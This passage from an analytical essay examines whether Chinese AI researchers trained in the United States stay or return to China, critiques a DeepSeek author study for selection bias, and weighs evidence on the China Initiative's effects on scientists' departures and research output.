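A stay rate counts every researcher equally, though some are more important than others. If the ten who went to China included the best of the hundred, the loss could be serious even with a stay rate of 87 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang report that the ten did tend to be very influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

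Yang Zhilin, the obvious example, was lead author of widely cited papers at Carnegie Mellon. In 2023 Yang founded Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars. The Straits Times describes the company's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, as ranked alongside flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One such departure may affect the competition between the two countries more than dozens of ordinary ones. The United States still benefits from Moonshot's work, because the company releases its models openly and many American startups build on them, but Washington would presumably rather have had the company in California.

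This objection is right about averages, but it is hard to turn into an admissions policy because nobody reviewing applications to Carnegie Mellon could have known which student would found Moonshot. Three of the 87 who stayed also became founders, starting companies in America. The share of founders was higher among the returnees, at two in ten, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

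Immigration rules may, however, push out founders in particular. CSET found that fewer than 20 percent of the international graduates who went into the private sector worked at small companies, compared with more than 40 percent of the Americans. It attributed this gap to immigration obstacles, including the lack of a suitable visa for entrepreneurs. There is no evidence that Yang left for this reason. The Straits Times dates Yang's return to 2019, which would put it before the 2020 proclamation, while Sheehan and Zhuang date it to 2023.

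### Why the DeepSeek study seems to disagree

A study of one Chinese company appears to contradict the high stay rates. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 researchers who wrote seven papers for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model developer. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them are now in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has a retention problem, because its institutions train researchers who leave.

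The study started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so it can't show what share of American-trained researchers return to China. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese students finish American doctorates, 900 stay, and 100 go back to China, where 40 of them join AI companies and publish. A study of researchers who publish at those companies will find 40 people with American doctorates, all of them returnees. It will look as though everyone trained in America goes home, when only 10 percent did.

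Now suppose that 990 of the 1,000 had stayed and only 10 had returned, 4 of them to AI companies. The study would find 4 people with American doctorates, and again all of them would be returnees. The proportion of returnees in the study can't be used to estimate the stay rate, because it hardly changes when the stay rate does. A similar study of Google's researchers in California would be just as misleading, because it would find almost no returnees.

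At DeepSeek, 70.3 percent of authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, a lower proportion than in the example. The rest may have been interns or outside collaborators.

Few of the 80 are comparable to the people CSET studied. Johnston and Zegart's first version of the research, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, reported that 63 percent of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States. In the 2026 version, only 13 had spent five years or more, about as long as a doctorate takes. Most of the 13 returned to China, and the Hoover Institution adds that how long people spent in America did not predict whether they stayed. But the same selection applies to those 13, since the sample excludes anyone who stayed in America and never worked with DeepSeek.

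The study is much better evidence about China's ability to train its own researchers. More than half of the authors with known careers never studied or worked at a foreign institution, and The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree.

### What the United States loses when a graduate leaves

Shvadron and colleagues also offer a way to estimate what the United States loses when a scientist leaves. They tracked which countries' companies and universities cite a scientist's papers in their patents, as a sign of who uses the research. American patent owners make about 70 percent of the world's patent citations to papers that emigrating graduates published before they left. For papers published after the move, the American share is about 50 percent, the same as for foreign science in general. The destination country's share rises from about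 2 percent to 10 percent.

Of every 100 patent citations to a graduate's later papers, about 70 come from the United States if the graduate stays and about 50 if the graduate leaves. The United States therefore loses 20 citations, a little under a third of the 70. The country the graduate moves to gains only 8 of these, and the other 12 go to third countries.

If the 1,000 Chinese graduates in the earlier example each received 100 citations and all stayed, then by the same figures American patents would account for 70,000 of the 100,000 citations. If 900 stayed and 100 left, the number would be 68,000, or about 3 percent fewer. If none of them had come to America and they had done equally good work abroad, it would be about 50,000. By this measure, the United States gains nine times as much from training these students as it loses when a tenth of them leave.

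This rough estimate probably understates the loss in some respects. Patents are a poor record of progress in AI, where the leading American companies keep much of their work secret and know-how spreads when people change jobs. The 10 percent is an average over all destinations, and China's share may well be higher. Citation counts also don't capture the harm from a strong competitor such as Moonshot. Graduates who stay also do somewhat better work early in their careers, with 10 percent more patent citations per paper, but Shvadron and his co-authors cannot tell whether better scientists stay or whether being in America makes scientists more productive.

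Even so, the loss from each departure would have to be many times larger to outweigh the benefits of training Chinese students. Most Chinese AI graduates have gone on to work in the United States, although the complaint in *The Stanford Review* that America trained China's AI researchers is true of some important people.

The high stay rates also complicate the case against restrictions. Since 2018 Chinese researchers have faced visa delays, investigations and talk of a ban on Chinese students, and other studies have found departures rising across the sciences. Yet even at the low end of the interval, 79 percent of the top AI researchers stayed over these six years. Restrictions may have pushed out some of the 13 who left, and without restrictions the number might have been 8, but they clearly did not drive out most of the top researchers.

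### Keeping researchers and attracting new ones

All of these stay rates cover only people who had already come to the United States, so they would look the same if Chinese students stopped arriving. They would stay high for a long time, because a group that loses 2.3 percent of its members a year takes about 30 years to shrink by half.

The evidence on new arrivals is more worrying. In an early sign, CSET reported in 2019 that the number of American universities saying foreign students had turned down their offers to study at home or in a third country instead had tripled between 2016 and 2018. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the flow of AI researchers into the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017 and that the decline became much steeper in the past year, though more researchers still arrive than leave. The figure covers researchers of every nationality,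 so policies toward China alone cannot explain the decline, but the rise in the share of Chinese researchers who stay in China is consistent with it.

Restrictions may account for part of the decline, but CSET's career data and Sheehan and Zhuang's sample of 100 researchers omit students who enrolled at Tsinghua instead after reading about canceled visas. To identify such students, researchers would need to follow Chinese undergraduates from the time they choose a graduate school, and none of these studies does.

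## Whether the China Initiative drove scientists away

Most of the evidence for the third premise, that restrictions and suspicion push scientists out or deter them from coming, concerns the years of the China Initiative. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched this Justice Department program in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage, including at universities. Investigators looked into about 150 academics, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), the preprint of the best-known study of the program's effects. Prosecutors charged about two dozen, most of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* (Lee, 2022).

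Prosecutors accused few of these academics of spying and more often charged them with hiding ties to China, such as a post at a Chinese university, from the agency that funded their research. Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 over Chinese ties missing from a grant application, and the government dropped all the charges a year later. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* reports that most cases ended in acquittals or hung juries, whereas Chemistry World reports that many ended in dismissal. Some prosecutions succeeded, including that of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, whom a jury convicted in December 2021 of lying to federal authorities about ties to a Chinese university and talent program.

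The Justice Department ended the initiative on February 23, 2022. According to Physics World, the department cited "perceptions that it unfairly painted Chinese Americans" and residents of Chinese origin as disloyal. Matthew Olsen, who announced the decision, maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the program. The department moved to a broader strategy against threats from several countries. In *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), H. Holden Thorp, the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote that the program had turned up very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China early.

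The program has not formally returned, though the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to restart it under another name. Some lawyers say it has come back in practice. *China Initiative 2.0* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, describing a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of people with links to China. Most had not led to charges. *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reports that civil rights advocates also think the program has returned in practice. Fisher's account is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how many investigations there are, because he sees only the people who seek a lawyer's help.

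### Departures before and after 2018

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, tried to measure how many scientists left. They used Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million papers, and identified scientists of Chinese descent by surname. They counted a scientist as having left if their first papers listed an American institution and their later papers listed only foreign ones. This includes both a doctoral student who publishes at Berkeley and then takes a job in Shanghai and a California-born professor named Wang who moves to Toronto. The group differs from the one in the talent trackers, which classify people by first degree.

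*Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the published study, reports that 19,955 such scientists left between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. Chinese students earned about 5,800 American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, more than twice the number of departures in the peak year.

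Critics of the initiative most often cite a 75 percent increase in departures after 2018. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions presents this increase as the effect of a "push factor". The study's supplement, which Chemistry World quotes, describes a departure rate "75% higher" in the last three years. That could mean that departures in 2021 were 75 percent above those in 2018, or that the average for 2019 to 2021 was 75 percent above the average for the previous nine years.

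| | 2021 was 75% above 2018 | Steady growth from 2010 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Departures in 2018 | about 1,500 | about 1,960 |
| Yearly growth before 2018 | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| Total departures, 2010–2021 (reported: 19,955) | about 17,200 | about 19,500 |
| Departures in 2021 above the earlier trend | about 800 | none |

On the first reading, about 1,800 people would have left in 2021 at the old growth rate, so about 800 people left who would otherwise have stayed. But smooth growth at these rates gives a total well below the reported total. The totals could match if departures had jumped soon after 2010 and then leveled off until 2018.

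Steady growth fits the total better. It can also account for the 75 percent increase without any change in 2018, because with growth of 10.2 percent a year, the average for the last three years is 74 percent above the average for the previous nine.

The yearly counts of moves to China in the *Caught in the Crossfire* preprint help decide between the readings. They total 370 in 2010, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021, so moves grew 14 percent a year before the initiative began and 12 percent a year afterward. The published figures for 2010 and 2021 are both about 17 percent higher than the preprint's. If the same is true of 2018, about 1,250 scientists moved to China that year. China's share of departures that year was probably no higher than the 67 percent it reached in 2021, so total departures were probably at least 1,850.

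That rules out the figure of 1,500, and most of the 800 extra departures with it. If there were 1,850 departures in 2018, the earlier growth rate predicts about 2,430 for 2021, roughly 200 fewer than observed. If there were 2,075, which would put China's share at 60 percent, it predicts about 200 more than observed. If the trend adds a fixed number of people each year instead of a fixed percentage, the observed count is 100 to 400 above it. The published counts are compatible with anything from no effect to a few hundred extra departures a year.

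They also can't show what would have happened without the initiative. The pandemic made it hard to move to China in 2020 and 2021, so departures might have fallen below the trend if nothing had been pushing people out. Papers also appear a year or more after the work, so some people who left because of the initiative would be missing from the data. On the other hand, the pool of scientists of Chinese descent was growing, and a larger pool produces more departures even if each person is no more likely to leave.

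China's own recruitment is a rival explanation for scientists leaving. China opened the Thousand Talents Program for senior scientists in 2008 and a version for younger ones in 2011, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. That study counts ethnically Chinese scientists who moved to China from anywhere abroad and published in highly selective journals. Their number rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026).

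Xie and colleagues' data on where scientists moved suggest that recruitment mattered. Scientists who only wanted to leave America could go to many countries, so pressure to leave should by itself increase moves to all of them. Between 2010 and 2021, yearly moves to China roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760, while moves elsewhere nearly doubled, from about 470 to 860. This is not conclusive, since people who feel unwelcome abroad may prefer to go home.

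### Fear among those who stayed

Xie and colleagues also used a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. It ran from December 2021 to March 2022, covering the initiative's last months and the weeks after it ended. Thirty-five percent felt unwelcome, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had considered leaving the country. Among those with federal grants, 45 percent wished to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

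The most quoted result is that 72 percent of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers. The *Caught in the Crossfire* preprint shows that this figure combines 51 percent who felt unsafe with 21 percent who were unsure. When the survey listed possible reasons for feeling unsafe, 67 percent chose investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 percent chose anti-Asian hate and violence, so the government was not the only reason.

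The survey's respondents volunteered, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which ran it, also opposed the initiative, and its director told Physics World that the program "was criminalizing academic activity". But the most frightened scientists may have avoided the survey, and it could not reach those who had already left. It also has no earlier round for comparison. Some of the fear predates the program. Agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, in 2015 on charges that the government later dropped. Xi told Chemistry World that a group of 15 people working on nine federal projects had shrunk to one person on one project.

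An earlier survey, by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li in 2021, compared Chinese scientists with others. About 51 percent of the Chinese scientists and 12 percent of the rest reported considerable fear of government surveillance, according to *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). General unease among academics is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Considering a move is much easier than making one, so the 61 percent is weak evidence of how many people will leave. Most leading Chinese-origin AI researchers stayed through these years. The survey is better evidence of a chilling effect on people who remain. Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 65 percent worried that collaborations with China would put them under suspicion. When scientists give up federally funded projects for such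 reasons, American research suffers a loss that stay rates don't measure.

Some evidence suggests that scientists acted on this fear. Applications to the National Science Foundation from Asian American researchers fell by 28 percent between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17 percent overall, according to Chemistry World. But the period begins seven years before the initiative, so it is unclear how much of the difference the initiative caused.

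### Studies with a comparison group

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) better separate the effect of investigations from everything else that happened after 2018. They study a parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In August 2018 the NIH director asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90 percent of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

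The study compares two groups of senior life scientists in the United States. One consists of 35,140 people who had written a paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The other has 78,086 people who had worked with foreign scientists during that period, but with nobody in China up to 2018. The investigations threatened the first group much more than the second, while a shock such as the pandemic's closure of laboratories hit both. The method, called *difference-in-differences*, measures how much more the first group changed:

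effect = (change in the group with Chinese ties) − (change in the comparison group)

Average citations fell for both groups between 2015–2018 and 2019–2021 because newer papers have had less time to be cited. The average for scientists with Chinese ties fell from 384 to 147, which is 38 percent of its earlier level. The comparison group's average fell from 114 to 48, which is 42 percent of its earlier level. The average for scientists with Chinese ties was therefore about 9 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the comparison group's.

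After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity, Jia and colleagues estimate that citations to papers in PubMed, a medical index, fell by about 10 percent. The number of papers fell by only about 2 percent. The two groups had followed similar paths until a gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. The declines were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or on work with China.

Most of this was probably a chilling effect. Even if all 214 scientists in the disclosed cases had belonged to the first group and had stopped publishing, they would account for less than half of the fall in papers and about a quarter of the fall in citations. In interviews with 12 scientists, several who had never been under investigation said they were reluctant to start projects with China because a reporting mistake could get them into trouble. The NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged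 "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers in a statement reported in *Pandora's Box*.

Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether citations fell because the papers declined in quality or because other scientists became less willing to cite them. Flynn and colleagues found that the share of references in Chinese papers that went to American work fell by 4 to 7 percent after 2016. Scientists with Chinese collaborators presumably get more of their citations from China, so some of the fall in their citations may reflect this change in what Chinese scientists cite.

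The NIH study is much weaker on departures. It finds "suggestive evidence" that scientists with Chinese ties became more likely than the comparison group to leave the United States, but few scientists moved. Among scientists with Chinese ties, Asian and non-Asian researchers lost about the same share of citations overall, although Asian researchers lost more on work that the NIH or Chinese funders had paid for. The study is therefore mainly about what happens to people who work with China, many of whom have no Chinese background.

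Flynn and colleagues examine migration directly, using career histories from ORCID, a website where researchers post their CVs. They compare students whose names suggest Chinese ethnicity with other students in science and engineering. Between 2016 and 2019, the ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to attend an American PhD program, and those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating.

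Suppose 100 ethnically Chinese students would once have come to the United States and 90 would have stayed. After these changes, 85 come and about 73 stay. The country loses about 17 graduates, 13 or 14 because fewer students arrived and about 3 because more graduates left. A study of people already in the United States would miss the loss from fewer arrivals, which is about four-fifths of the total.

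Students who turned away from America were more likely to go to another English-speaking country, which better universities and jobs in China cannot easily explain. The effect also extended to ethnically Chinese students from outside China, which is consistent with hostility toward Chinese people putting them off. This is the best available evidence that suspicion deters people from coming.

But the evidence from Flynn and colleagues is about suspicion in general, because the chilling effect they find began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative. They compare the years before and after Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, in which he attacked China. The initiative may have made the chilling effect worse, but ending the program would not necessarily remove the fear.

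The same study finds that ethnically Chinese scientists working in the United States published 2 to 6 percent less than similar colleagues after 2016, and that the rate at which they stopped publishing altogether rose by 7 percent. These effects are modest, as the study acknowledges, but it predicts that they will grow if policies become harsher.

### Computer scientists

None of these comparisons isolates AI. The NIH study covers the life sciences, and Flynn and colleagues combine science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Of the 2,621 scientists who left in 2021 in Xie and colleagues' data, over 1,000 were in the life sciences and around 900 in mathematics and the physical sciences. The remaining 700 or so were in engineering, computer science and the social sciences, and only some of them were AI researchers.

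*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examines 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States and finds that about half had started since the China Initiative began in 2018. The paper interprets this as damage from U.S.-China tensions, especially among mid- and late-career professors. But rapid hiring would produce the same pattern. The paper reports that the group has grown by about 10 percent a year since 2000, and at that rate 49 percent would have joined in the last seven years even if nobody had left. The data cover only current professors, so they can't show whether others left.

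The best-known AI researcher to leave is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision specialist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead a new AI institute in Beijing. The timing is consistent with the China Initiative having helped drive him away, but the offer of a state-backed institute was a powerful attraction in itself. How much such departures harm the United States is also disputed. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argue in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* that the return of eminent scientists to China may damage American interests less than many people imagine.

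AI researchers could be more or less sensitive to investigations than the scientists in these studies. In Xie and colleagues' survey, engineering and computer science faculty were more likely than others to fear conducting research and to avoid federal grants. But much of the leading AI work happens at companies that do not need those grants, so researchers there do not risk making mistakes on grant forms. Nobody has yet compared Chinese-origin AI researchers with similar colleagues from other countries before and after 2018. The career histories that NeurIPS authors enter on OpenReview might make such a study possible.
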